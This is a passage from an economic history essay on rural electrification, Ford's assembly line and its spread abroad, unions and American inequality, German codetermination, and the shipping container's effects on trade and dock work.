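| United States, 1935 | 10.9% | Farms |
| Britain, 1936–37 | about 18% | Farms and horticultural premises |
| France, 1937 | 96% | Communes |
| France, 1937 | nearly 90% | Whole population |

These numbers still leave a large gap. If half of the French population lived in towns and all of them had power, about 80 percent of rural people must have had it too. Many of those rural people were not farmers, and a farmhouse with one lamp may have counted the same as a farm with electric motors. The claim about Germany is harder to assess. In 1938 a member of Parliament asked the British transport minister how Britain's farms compared with those of Germany, Holland, Denmark and Sweden. According to Hansard (1938), the official record of Parliament, the minister had no information to make the comparison. The 90 percent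 figure for German farms needs a source that shows who counted them and how.

France and the United States differed in rural settlement as well as politics. Coutard notes that rural people in France tended to live in villages, whereas American farmhouses stood alone on their land. A short line into a village could reach dozens of homes, so the French countryside had some of the cost advantages of a town.

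France also spent a great deal of public money. A 1923 law set the terms of state subsidies, which went to municipal utilities and farmers' cooperatives, not private companies. By the end of 1940 the programme had committed more than 8 billion francs, about half of it supplied by the state in grants and cheap advances. A fund created in 1936 drew on a levy on electricity sales, set at 2.8 percent in towns and 0.56 percent in rural areas. French politicians justified such transfers by the losses that rural families had suffered in the First World War and by a wish to keep people on the land, more than by expected profit.

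France had both villages and subsidies, so its experience cannot show how much each contributed. Britain's experience suggests that a dense population was not enough. Britain was far more crowded than the United States and had a national grid, but over 80 percent of its farms had no electricity supply. The American record after 1935 is better evidence, because farmhouses remained scattered and more than 90 percent of them had electricity by the mid-1950s. Isolation made electrification more expensive and gave private companies a reason to wait, but did not prevent it.

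### What electricity did for farms

Kitchens and Fishback estimated the effect of the REA's loans in 1,377 rural counties. They compared how farm output, land values and other outcomes changed over the 1930s in counties that received more REA money per farm and in counties that received less or none. They controlled for each county's starting conditions, its other federal aid, and its distance from existing power stations and transmission lines, because the REA favoured places where connection would be cheap. They also checked whether the loans of the late 1930s were associated with changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed. With the full set of controls, they were not.

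In the counties with loans, the value of farm output fell by about 12 percent over the decade. Estimates in the 2013 version of the study imply that it would have fallen by about 15 percent without the average loan of $77 per farm. Land and buildings lost about 16 percent of their value per acre, compared with an estimated 20 percent without the loans. The loans also accounted for roughly an eighth of the fall in infant mortality. Their effects outside farming were mostly small, a conclusion Kitchens and Fishback kept in their 2015 article.

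The check on the 1920s rules out many long-standing differences between counties, but not all that could matter. A cooperative needed local people who could hold meetings, secure a power contract and persuade their neighbours. Counties with such people may have coped better with the Depression for reasons other than electricity.

The programme also cost taxpayers little. Its low interest rate was worth about 19 percent of the sum borrowed, compared with a 5 percent mortgage. But at the end of 1942 fewer than 1 percent of borrowers were behind on repaying their principal, and more than half were ahead of schedule.

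Lewis and Severnini instead compared 2,162 rural counties by their distance from large power plants. More than 600 of these plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near one were more likely to get electricity. Companies chose the sites for their fuel, cooling water and access to city markets, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so the builders were probably not following trends in farming. Being closer to a plant slowed the decline of the farm population and raised the value of farmland and houses, but had no significant effect on local incomes or total population.

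They used these land values to estimate what access was worth to a household, since the extra amount people will pay for a farm with electricity is a measure of how much they value it. Each ten miles nearer to a power plant raised the share of farms with electricity by about 0.34 percentage points and the value of farmland by about 0.45 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that going from no electricity to full electricity would raise land values by about 132 percent. With land worth $11.35 an acre per year and 306,245 acres of farmland in the average county, that comes to $4.6 million a year per county in 1990 dollars, or about $2,400 per farm, which is 24 percent of annual income. They attribute some 60 percent of the gain to better homes and the rest to more productive farming.

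The 24 percent estimate is uncertain. It isn't based on asking households or observing what they paid, and it extrapolates from a very small change in access to the full change from none to all. If a new plant also raised nearby land values by, for instance, creating jobs, the method would count that increase as a benefit of farm electricity. But the estimate is so far above the cost of the lines that a much smaller one would still support Lewis and Severnini's conclusion that the lines were worth building even with fewer than four farms per mile.

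Their most surprising result is that, in 2000, counties that gained most of their access to electricity in the 1930s had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than counties that gained it in the next two decades. The two groups had grown similarly between 1910 and 1930, and both had full service by 1960. Near cities, electricity seems to have drawn suburban growth to the counties that had it early rather than to others, and farming there shrank. In remote areas, a stronger farm sector appears to have supported local shops and builders.

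Much of this difference may come from people and firms choosing one county over another, so earlier electrification would not necessarily have made the whole country 15 percent larger. Still, the order in which places got electricity affected them long after everyone had it. In the 1930s that order depended partly on where engineers could build cheaply and partly on which communities could organise a cooperative and win a loan.

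### Housework and unequal access

Electricity made housework much less exhausting. A washing machine saved about nine hours a week, and an electric pump could save a rural household from walking a mile a day to fetch water. According to Technology's Stories, the REA publicised a report in which agricultural engineers found that indoor chores took 1.9 hours less each day on farms lit by electricity than on farms lit by gas. In 1936 the director of a French supply company, opening an electrified village, asked why husbands should not buy the right equipment to give their wives the equivalent of a 40-hour week.

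Lewis and Severnini cite research by the economist Valerie Ramey which found that Americans spent roughly as much time on housework in 1960 as in 1920. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had observed in 1976 that the new machines reduced the drudgery of housework but not the hours. A washing machine shortens the time each load takes, but it does not determine how often a family washes its clothes or who does the washing. Families used the time they saved for other work in the home, which Lewis has linked to better health among children. Ramey's figures cover the whole country and do not follow farm families before and after connection, so some households may well have gained leisure. Vaheesan thinks electric homes deepened the division of labour between men and women.

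Vaheesan writes that electric modernisation reached white Americans before Black and brown Americans, largely because of racist federal housing policy. The link to housing policy is plausible, since Federal Housing Administration loans could pay for wiring and appliances, and a nearby line would be much less useful to a family denied that credit. He gives no figures for the length of the delay. His account conflicts with Lewis and Severnini's statement that federal credit allowed "virtually all" American households to take full advantage of electricity. Their data are county averages, which could rise while Black families in the same county waited.

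### Modern trials of access

Recent studies in poorer countries have found much smaller benefits. In Kenya, the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram ran a randomised trial that varied the price of a grid connection for rural households. Demand fell sharply as the price rose. Newly connected households used very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful medium-run effects on their economic circumstances, health or schooling. Random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence about cause and effect than either of the American studies.

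Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas studied India's national electrification programme, which used a population cutoff of 300 to decide which villages qualified. Villages just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so the programme probably caused any sudden difference between them. Electricity use rose, but measures of economic development changed little. This result applies mainly to villages of around 300 people, and larger ones may have had more to gain. Lewis and Severnini also cite more favourable studies, which found higher employment among women in South Africa and faster local development in Brazil.

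They suggest that credit may explain why American farms gained so much more. American families could borrow to buy a pump or a washing machine, while a Kenyan family with a new connection and no savings might be able to run only a few lamps. Lack of credit would also reduce what people could pay for the connection itself, so the Kenyan prices would understate how much they wanted it. Kitchens and Fishback note that incomes in many of the areas the REA served were at the level of developing countries today, which weakens the case that the general wealth of the United States explains the difference.

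Other explanations are possible. American farmers could sell more milk and eggs to growing cities, and a family whose supply often fails has less reason to buy a refrigerator. The trials also followed people for a few years, whereas some differences between American counties appeared only after 1960. Neither American study shows what a line alone would have done, because the REA offered lines, wiring loans and advice together, and new power plants opened while federal credit was widely available.

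Governments planning rural electrification today therefore have a reason to budget for household wiring, appliances and reliable supply as well as power lines. The case for credit, however, still rests on a comparison between very different countries. A trial could test it by connecting every household in a group of villages and offering appliance loans to half of them at random.

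## Assembly lines and the division of their gains, 1908 to 1980

American factories had electricity decades before most farms did, but for a long time it did little to raise factory output. The large gains came when manufacturers rebuilt their plants around electric motors, as Henry Ford did at his car factory in Highland Park, near Detroit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany all adopted Ford's methods, so we can compare who gained from them in each country.

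### Motors in place of shafts

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. Managers had to place each machine where a belt could reach it, even if workers had to carry parts back and forth across the building.

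In 1900, about two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David tried to explain the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Many owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Putting a separate motor on each machine offered larger gains, because managers could then rearrange the work and house it in a lighter, single-storey building. But the main reason David gave, as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, was that it was not profitable to replace old plants that still worked.

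Suppose, with invented figures, that an old steam-driven plant spends $9 per unit on wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant would spend $7, plus $3 to repay the cost of the building and motors. An owner who has already paid for the steam plant does better to keep it. Someone with no plant would choose the electric one, because a new steam plant would also cost money to build. Growing industries therefore electrified first, while others waited for their buildings to wear out.

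Power also became cheaper in the 1910s, as utilities like Insull's competed for factory customers, and in the 1920s motors came to supply more than half of factory power. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that motors saved energy, but that the greater benefit was more output from the same labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the new kind of factory to markedly faster growth in manufacturing productivity after the First World War. They also point to the end of mass immigration, which had made labour more expensive and given owners a reason to save it. David had earlier estimated that growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. This is only a correlation between industries, and firms that bought motors often reorganised their work at the same time.

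### The line at Highland Park

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. At his earlier plant in Detroit, perhaps 15 teams assembled cars at separate wooden stands, each surrounded by piles of parts, according to the historian David Hounshell, quoted in Assembly Magazine. Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* traces how Ford's engineers replaced this arrangement.

Assembly lines needed interchangeable parts, which American armouries had pursued since the early nineteenth century. If workers had to file parts to make them fit, nobody could predict how long each job would take, and a moving line would keep stopping. Ford's engineers got the necessary accuracy from single-purpose machines, such as one that drilled about 45 holes in an engine block from four sides at once. An operator could quickly learn to run such a machine, but it was useless for making anything else.

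The first moving line, in April 1913, made magnetos, which supplied the spark for the engine. One worker had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. According to *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*, dividing the job among 29 workers cut the labour per magneto to 13 minutes, and later changes cut it to five. Assembly Magazine reports that 14 workers eventually made 1,335 a day, which would be one every 22 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

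In October 1913 a rope and windlass dragged a car chassis along a 150-foot line of 140 assemblers. Final assembly had taken 12½ hours of labour per car, and the line soon cut this to less than three. By the spring of 1914, with a chain to move the cars, it took 93 minutes. The Henry Ford museum's *K-12 Research Guide* says that by April 1914 three parallel lines could turn out more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, or one every 24 seconds. The museum's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* mistakenly describes the 93 minutes as the time between finished cars. Assembling 1,200 chassis in an eight-hour shift took about 230 assemblers at the new rate, and would have taken nearly 1,900 at the old one. The comparison leaves out the labour of making the parts.

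Customers received much of the gain. The Model T touring car cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s, although most other prices had risen considerably.

### Repetitive work and the five-dollar day

*How the Model T Was Assembled* (Weber, 2008) lists the 45 operations on the chassis line. In the first, three men fixed four mudguard brackets to a frame every 48 seconds, or 600 times in eight hours. Many workers disliked the line and left. In 1913 Ford hired about 52,000 people to keep roughly 14,000 jobs filled.

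In January 1914 Ford announced that it would pay $5 for an eight-hour day, instead of about $2.34 for nine hours. Crowds of applicants gathered outside the plant. About half of the $5 was officially a share of profits. The company paid this share only to workers whose private lives met its standards, and it sent investigators to their homes to check. The raise did not make the work easier. In a letter written later that month, now held by The Henry Ford museum, the wife of an assembly-line worker angrily asked Henry Ford to look into how the company was treating her husband.

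The economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers examined Ford's records in a 1987 article, "Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?" An efficiency wage is one above the market rate that pays for itself, at least in part, because workers stay longer or work harder. Annual turnover at Ford fell from 370 percent of the workforce in 1913 to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915. Raff and Summers thought the savings from lower turnover were too small to justify the raise, but they also found that productivity and profits rose. It is uncertain how much the raise contributed to these changes, because the company was still installing the moving line and a recession in 1914 made workers everywhere more reluctant to quit. In a later article, Raff suggested that Ford had also raised wages to prevent disruption by workers who could now stop the whole plant.

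Ford's 14,000 workers could not have bought more than a small part of an annual output of over 200,000 cars, which counts against the popular explanation that he raised pay to $5 a day so that they could afford them. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein also rejects the idea that Ford was an early advocate of mass consumption, in a discussion of Stefan Link's book *Forging Global Fordism* (Lichtenstein, Ironside and colleagues, 2022, *Roundtable XXIII-28*). The moving assembly line did not force carmakers to pay $5 either, since others adopted similar lines without doubling wages. Inflation halved the value of Ford's $5 within about six years. The company's remaining profits went to very few people. In the 1930s the Ford Motor Company had three shareholders, all from the Ford family, while General Motors paid dividends to 375,000.

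### Steady volume and the strike at Flint

Single-purpose machines also made it expensive to produce small quantities or to change the product. A hypothetical $500,000 set of tools adds $5 to the cost of each car if it is used to make 100,000 cars, but $50 if it is used to make 10,000. When Ford replaced the Model T in 1927, the company stopped making cars for about six months while it rebuilt its machinery and rearranged its plants. Soviet planners ran into the problem of small quantities in 1928, when they told Ford's negotiator, Charles Sorensen, that they wanted a factory to build 12,500 vehicles a year. Sorensen burst out laughing, because Ford made that many in a matter of days.

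An assembly line also makes workers depend on one another. If one station stops, those after it soon run out of parts and those before it have nowhere to send theirs. This gave workers a chokepoint, a place where a few people can stop an entire technical system.

The United Automobile Workers (UAW), then a small union, struck General Motors at two plants, one in Flint, Michigan, and one in Cleveland, that held the dies for stamping the bodies of most of the company's cars. Workers in Cleveland stopped work on 28 December 1936, and two days later workers in Flint sat down beside their machines and refused to leave. By staying inside, they kept the company from running the plant with replacements, and the police could not attack without risking damage to the equipment. On 1 February they also seized the plant that made Chevrolet's engines. By then a few thousand people had almost halted production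 at a company with some 200,000 employees. General Motors agreed to bargain with the union on 11 February.

The dies made such a strike possible, but its success depended on the governor of Michigan, Frank Murphy. A judge had ordered the strikers out, but Murphy sent the National Guard to Flint to prevent violence and declined to use it to clear the plants. Another governor might well have cleared them, as governors had in many earlier strikes. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could dismiss sit-down strikers, and the tactic largely disappeared, although the factories were as interdependent as before. Workers could still stop a plant by walking out, and dockworkers had similar power over a port.

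### The same methods in Gorky and Nazi Germany

"Fordism" became a common name for Ford's methods and for the hopes people attached to them. Link, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *How Stalin and the Nazis Tried to Copy Henry Ford* (2021), argues that Fordism spread abroad mainly in the 1930s, and that governments preparing for military competition did more to spread it than firms seeking profit. Engineers from Italy, Germany, Russia and Japan spent weeks or even years at Ford's later River Rouge plant in Dearborn, which the company opened freely to visitors.

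Governments acquired mass-production technology in different ways. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign firms own factories, so it had to buy machines and expertise with foreign currency. It raised the money largely by exporting grain, which it requisitioned from starving peasants. By the time it ended its agreement with Ford in 1934, it had spent about $4 million on machines and nearly $17 million on Ford cars. Nazi Germany spent far less because Ford and General Motors already had German factories, and strict controls on sending money abroad forced them to reinvest their profits there. In Japan, a 1936 law discriminated so heavily against the two companies that they eventually left, and Nissan and Toyota acquired their machinery and hired their engineers.

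The Soviet plant at Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, opened in 1932. Its workers did the same repetitive jobs as workers in Detroit, and its managers also struggled with very high labour turnover. The line broke down often. The government made matters worse by celebrating "Stakhanovites", workers who far exceeded their quotas, because a worker on an assembly line who doubles his output only piles up parts in front of the next station. Stalin's purges then killed several of the people who had brought the technology from Detroit.

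The historian Roman Köster points out in the discussion by Lichtenstein and colleagues that neither regime copied Ford's high wages. The Nazis had abolished independent unions in 1933 and held wages down while output recovered. More than 300,000 Germans paid into a savings scheme for a Volkswagen, but the factory turned to military work and none of them received a car before the war ended. During the war German arms factories relied heavily on foreign workers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates, because flow production, in which work passes steadily from one station to the next, could use untrained people. The historian Alexandra Oberländer, citing Link, reports that working weeks reached up to 69 hours in March 1944 and that productivity had more than doubled since 1941.

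American workers might have earned more than Soviet ones under any government, because the United States was much richer. The two dictatorships also put an unusually large share of their output into weapons. But the German case shows that output per worker can rise quickly while workers gain nothing, if the state removes their freedom to quit or bargain. The Gorky plant was as easy to stop as any in Flint, and German bombers halted its production for months in 1943. But its workers had no independent union to organise a stoppage, so those who objected to their conditions mostly left.

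Historians still disagree about how much coercion contributed to production. Soviet engineers had the bombed plant running again in five months, with a better layout than before. Link stresses the Soviet state's power to move people and materials without organised opposition. Oberländer doubts that force alone could have achieved this in a country fighting for survival. In reply, Link accepts that patriotism must be part of the explanation.

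### From the Wagner Act to the Treaty of Detroit

In the United States the law began to favour unions in 1935, when the National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, protected workers who joined a union and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority had chosen. It left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. Large employers ignored it at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down, but the Court upheld it in April 1937, two months after the Flint strike.

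Union leaders promised not to strike during the Second World War, and in return the National War Labor Board helped them recruit members. At many plants with defence contracts, new employees became union members unless they opted out within 15 days. The Board also limited general wage increases while allowing larger ones for the lowest paid, which narrowed pay gaps between workers.

After the war the UAW's Walter Reuther tried to win a say in how General Motors divided its income. He demanded a 30 percent raise with no increase in car prices, and asked the company to open its books if it said it could not afford the raise. After a 113-day strike, the union won a smaller raise but no influence over prices. In May 1950 the two sides signed a five-year contract that *Fortune* magazine named the "Treaty of Detroit". It included pensions, help with health insurance, and a wage formula first used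 in their 1948 contract.

The formula raised wages with the cost of living and added a fixed amount each year to reflect productivity growth, set at four cents an hour in 1950. If a worker earned $1.60 an hour and prices rose by 5 percent, the contract would add eight cents for inflation and four for productivity, making $1.72. The worker could then buy about 2.4 percent more than the year before.

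General Motors could plan models and investment without fear of a major strike for five years, and it kept control of those decisions. Because mass production had high fixed costs, the company lost heavily when its plants stood idle, so it had a reason to pay to avoid strikes. The union could demand that payment because it now had legal protection and a large membership. Other big manufacturers signed similar contracts.

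The arrangement came under strain in the 1970s. *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) notes that many contracts, including those in cars and steel, still provided raises in line with the productivity growth expected before 1973. Wages under these contracts did not adjust when productivity growth slowed. A deep recession in the early 1980s and tougher employers forced unions to make concessions.

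### Seats on the board in Germany

West German manufacturers used much the same machinery under a different political settlement. In 1951, after unions threatened to strike, parliament gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies. These boards appoint managers and approve major decisions. A 1952 law gave workers a third of the seats in many other companies. In 1976 parliament raised the share to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but gave a tie-breaking vote to the chair, whom the shareholders can choose. Employees also elect works councils, which have rights over matters such as working hours and must negotiate with managers about large layoffs. Germans call this system codetermination.

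Board seats gave German workers a formal voice in the kinds of decisions that General Motors had kept for itself. It is harder to tell whether they also raised pay, because companies with worker directors are usually larger and older than those without. "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, gets round this problem by comparing German companies founded shortly before and after 10 August 1994. A reform exempted smaller stock corporations founded after that date from giving workers a third of their board seats, while those founded earlier generally still had to. The two groups otherwise differed little.

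They found that worker directors did not raise wages or tie pay more closely to company performance. Companies with worker directors had more capital, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers sat on the board. A larger share of these companies' income also went to capital. This is strong evidence about minority representation in fairly young companies, but it does not show what effect holding half the seats had at a steel company in the 1950s. Most German wages were also set by industry-wide agreements, so individual boards had less to decide. The study suggests that giving workers a third of the seats, without other bargaining power, does not shift the gains towards them.

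The historian Wayne Lewchuk found that British car factories used techniques "surprisingly similar" to American ones, but British workers kept more control over the pace and organisation of their work. Many British managers relied on piece rates, paying workers for each item they made, whereas Ford had relied on supervision and the speed of the line.

### How far unions narrowed American incomes

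American incomes were very unequal in the 1920s, when the assembly line was already well established, and became much more equal between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Union membership rose steeply in the same period, but the federal government did not regularly ask individuals about it until 1973. To cover the earlier years, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) compiled more than 500 opinion surveys, mostly by Gallup, of about 980,000 people between 1936 and 1986 in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*. The share of households with a union member was between 11 and 15 percent in the late 1930s and roughly doubled during the Second World War.

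Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar nonunion households, and the advantage was larger for people who were less educated or not white. These people were also especially likely to belong to unions from the 1940s to the 1960s, so unions raised the incomes of many households that would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

Farber and colleagues measured the total effect with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all households have the same income and one if a single household has all the income. They estimated what the distribution would have been without unions by giving more weight to non-union households that resembled union ones. This method assumes that unions affect only their own members. They also related inequality to union membership over time, first nationally and then state by state, an approach that allows for effects on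 other workers.

| Method | Share of the 1936–68 fall in inequality due to unions | Share of the 1968–2014 rise due to their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing households | 24% | 10% |
| National trends | 35% | 21% |
| Differences between states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The national estimate is the least reliable because many other things changed in the same years. Comparing states rules out anything that affected them all alike, including new technology available nationwide. But a state's unions might still have grown because of local conditions that also reduced inequality.

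To deal with this, Farber and colleagues looked for union growth that came from federal policy. They used the number of workers who joined through the procedures of the Wagner Act between 1935 and 1938, and the value of each state's defence contracts between 1940 and 1945, both relative to population. Union membership grew more in states with more of either. The estimates imply that when union membership rose by ten percentage points, the richest tenth's share of income fell by 6.2 points and labour's share rose by 3.3.

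War production might have reduced inequality directly, by creating jobs for less educated workers. During the Korean War, largely the same states won defence contracts, but the government did not require their factories to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed in step with the contracts, which makes a direct effect less likely. Farber and colleagues still advise "extreme caution" in applying the estimates to other periods, and the Wagner Act evidence on its own cannot rule out that unions had no effect on the income share of the richest tenth.

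Goldin and Katz explain much of the same history by schooling. In their model, new technology raises the demand for educated workers at a fairly steady rate, and the extra pay of college graduates depends on whether the supply keeps up:

log(college wage ÷ non-college wage) = demand for college workers − (1/σ) × log(college workers ÷ non-college workers)

Here σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Goldin and Katz estimate it at 1.64, so a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers their relative wage by about 6.1 percent. Between 1915 and 1960, relative supply grew about 1 percent a year faster than relative demand, which would reduce the relative wage by about 0.6 percent a year. After 1980, supply grew more slowly, and the college wage advantage returned to its 1915 level.

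Their model fits most of the century well, but it does not predict how far college graduates' pay advantage fell in the 1940s. They had to add a separate adjustment for 1949, which implies that graduates' relative wage was about 13 percent lower than supply and demand would suggest. They attribute this to unions, wartime wage policy and strong demand for production workers, without separating the three. A model of the pay gap between graduates and others also cannot explain pay differences among people with the same schooling, or how income is divided between wages and profits.

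The union explanation has gaps as well. Pay differences began to narrow shortly before 1920, long before the Wagner Act, and most estimates attribute a quarter or less of the later fall in inequality to unions. In the household comparison, unions account for about 80 percent of the narrowing of the gap between poor and middle-income households from 1936 to 1968, but only about 18 percent of the fall in the college advantage. The two explanations therefore mostly concern different parts of the income distribution, and Farber and colleagues find a significant role for education too. Neither explanation treats technology as the direct cause of the swings in inequality. In Goldin and Katz's account, demand for skill grew fairly steadily, while the supply of educated people varied more and depended heavily on public spending on schools.

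### Was mass production itself a choice?

Michael Piore and Charles Sabel argued in *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984) that politics had decided the rise of mass production as well as the division of its gains. In the nineteenth century, skilled workers in districts such as Lyon (silk) and Sheffield (steel and cutlery) used adaptable machines to make a changing range of goods. Piore and Sabel thought this "flexible specialization" could have developed much further, and that mass production prevailed because of who held power and wealth and how governments shaped markets. Sabel and the historian Jonathan Zeitlin made a similar case in a 1985 article on historical alternatives to mass production.

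The usual reply is that mass production was cheaper, which is persuasive for a standard product with a very large market but weaker where designs change often. At Highland Park, the labour needed for final assembly fell by almost nine-tenths within a year, and no network of workshops is known to have made a comparable car for anything like the price of a Model T. But Lichtenstein notes that even Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run, which looked like an assembly line, built perhaps 50 or 100 similar aircraft and then stopped to alter the design. In the car industry, General Motors overtook Ford in the late 1920s by offering more variety and changing its models regularly.

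Link criticises Zeitlin and his collaborators for concentrating on firms in competitive markets and ignoring the Soviet Union. Soviet planners chose mass production for reasons of state, before they had a large market for cars, which supports the claim that it was a political choice. But they also chose it because it let untrained workers build tanks. They limited variety to make it work, building 15 models of aircraft during the Second World War to Germany's 65. Governments could decide whether to pursue large volumes of standard goods, but once they did, the cost advantage of the assembly line was hard to ignore.

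Carmakers had more freedom in how to organise the work. In 1974 the Swedish carmaker Volvo opened a plant at Kalmar where small teams assembled large sections of a car on movable carriers instead of a conventional line. Swedish unions were strong, unemployment was low, and workers kept leaving Volvo's ordinary plants, much as they had left Ford's in 1913. Kalmar stayed open for twenty years, but few other carmakers copied it.

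## Shipping containers, trade and dock work, 1956 to today

The shipping container changed ports much as the assembly line had changed factories. Each worker could move far more cargo, and the gains were largest where people rebuilt everything else around the container. But carmakers hired more people as output grew, while ports needed far fewer dockworkers even as trade boomed. Unions and governments responded to these job losses in very different ways, so ports help show what a political settlement can do for workers replaced by machines.

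### From loose cargo to a standard box

Before containers, dockworkers loaded individual barrels, sacks and crates onto ships, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its working time in port. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France. The ocean voyage made up about 24 percent of the total and the ports 49 percent, so faster ships could save little and most of the possible savings were on the docks.

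Railway companies had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War. Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company in North Carolina, planned the whole journey around the box, from the factory to the customer. On 26 April 1956 his converted tanker, the Ideal-X, left Newark for Houston with 58 containers on a reinforced deck. The cranes had also been designed for other work. The first crane built for containers started operating in January 1959 and could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what an average gang of dockworkers could handle. Because ships now spent much less time in port, building larger ones became profitable.

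The consulting firm McKinsey measured the effects of containers in Britain and continental Europe between 1965 and 1970–71. Dock labour productivity rose from 1.7 to 30 tons an hour, and the average ship more than doubled in size. On the route between Europe and Australia, insurance fell from 24 pence to 4 pence a ton because sealed boxes reduced theft and damage. The journey took 34 days instead of 70, which also saved interest on the goods in transit. At 15 percent a year, the interest on a ton of cargo worth £60 is about £1.73 over 70 days and 84 pence over 34.

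Containers would not have worked on a large scale if every shipping line had kept its own size of box. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board chose containers 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and it limited construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted these lengths in 1964, along with some smaller sizes that European countries wanted, and settled rules for strength and lifting in 1965. Companies could then buy containers to lease out, knowing that any modern port could handle them. The economics of shipping favoured a common size, but subsidies and international bargaining determined which one.

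Few people expected containers to transform trade. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that they would help New York's factories by making it cheaper to ship goods to the American South. He did not foresee that cheap transport would also bring in foreign goods that competed with the factories' own. The Vietnam War sped up adoption in Asia. By 1970 half of American military cargo on the main routes to Vietnam travelled in containers, and Asian exporters could fill the empty containers on the return trip.

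### How American regulation delayed the gains

McLean wanted to sell a single journey by truck, ship and train, but American law treated these as separate industries, and he had to give up his trucking company to own a shipping line. The Interstate Commerce Commission controlled the rates of railways and most long-distance trucking firms, while a different agency oversaw ocean shipping. Many rates depended on a container's contents, so a container of expensive goods could cost more to move than one of cheap goods, even though the work was the same. A shipping line could not easily offer a customer one door-to-door price, or promise a railway a large volume of traffic in exchange for a discount.

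Congress removed most of these obstacles in the 1980s. Two laws passed in 1980 let trucking firms and railways negotiate prices much more freely. The Shipping Act of 1984 made it easier for ocean lines to offer door-to-door rates and sign long-term contracts with customers. Steadier traffic justified investment in equipment for inland journeys. In 1984 American President Lines began running trains across the country with containers stacked two high, which roughly doubled what a train could carry without doubling its crew.

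Computers and larger ships were also cutting costs, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from these reforms. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) cites two American studies that found dockworkers' earnings rose after deregulation. One found a rise in absolute terms, and the other found a rise relative to workers outside transport. Both studies compare the people who held dock jobs in different years, so they do not follow those who had already left.

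### Two estimates of the effect on trade

The larger of the two estimates by Bernhofen and colleagues for trade between rich countries, an increase of about 1,240 percent over 15 years, is based on differences in when pairs of countries adopted containers. When both countries had container facilities, trade between them grew 2.7-fold in about five years, relative to pairs without them. It grew a further 2.3-fold in the next five years and 2.2-fold in the five after that. Multiplied together, these come to 13.4 times the original level.

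The calculation allows for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, but it cannot rule out that two countries built container facilities because they expected to trade more with each other. Before adoption, trade between future adopters grew about as fast as other trade in the main version for rich countries, but not in some alternative versions. In the full sample, it was already growing about 35 percent faster over five years.

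The smaller figure, 17.4 percent, is the extra growth in trade in goods that fitted into containers, compared with goods that did not. It relies on a 1968 list by German engineers of which goods fitted, which excluded, for instance, assembled cars and heavy machinery. A new alliance or a general boom should increase trade in both kinds of goods, so a difference between them is better evidence that containers were the cause. The difference appeared in the first five years and did not clearly grow after that.

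This comparison probably misses part of the effect. If better railways and less crowded docks also helped trade in goods that did not fit in containers, the method subtracts that benefit. Some goods on the "unsuitable" list also went into containers later, after refrigerated ones arrived. When Bernhofen and colleagues removed goods that the United States was commonly importing in containers by 2003, the estimated advantage rose to 85 percent after ten years. But in this version there are signs that trade in suitable goods was already growing faster before adoption, so the larger estimate is less reliable.

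Other economists give tariff cuts more credit than containers. Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand found in 2001 that tariff cuts were more than three times as important as falling transport costs in explaining the growth of trade between rich countries from the late 1950s to the late 1980s. David Hummels found that ocean shipping rates rose between 1974 and 1984 because expensive oil outweighed the savings from containers. Bernhofen and colleagues reply that shipping rates leave out most of the journey's cost, and that Baier and Bergstrand's measure implausibly implies that transport became more expensive for Austria. Baier and Bergstrand's model also excludes trade in parts between factories in different countries, which cheap and reliable transport encouraged.

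These are fair objections, but they do not establish that containers mattered more than trade policy. Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that trade between two countries rose by 194 percent over 15 years when both belonged to the GATT, the main international trade agreement, and by 68 percent when they had a regional trade agreement. Containers come out far ahead only if one uses the 1,240 percent estimate, which they trust less. The container effect was also weaker for poorer countries, which often lacked the roads and railways to carry the boxes inland. A power line was likewise more useful to a farmer who could buy a pump.

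### Why the old docks closed

Newer container terminals took cargo from older docks nearby: Newark from New York, Oakland from San Francisco, and Tilbury and Felixstowe from London. Dockworkers in these places had different agreements with their employers (described below), so labour relations are unlikely to be the main reason for the shift. Container terminals needed deep water, good road and rail connections and plenty of land. London's docks were difficult to reach even for many older ships, and larger ships had to unload onto smaller vessels near the mouth of the river. The docks began to close in 1967, and by 1983 only Tilbury was left.

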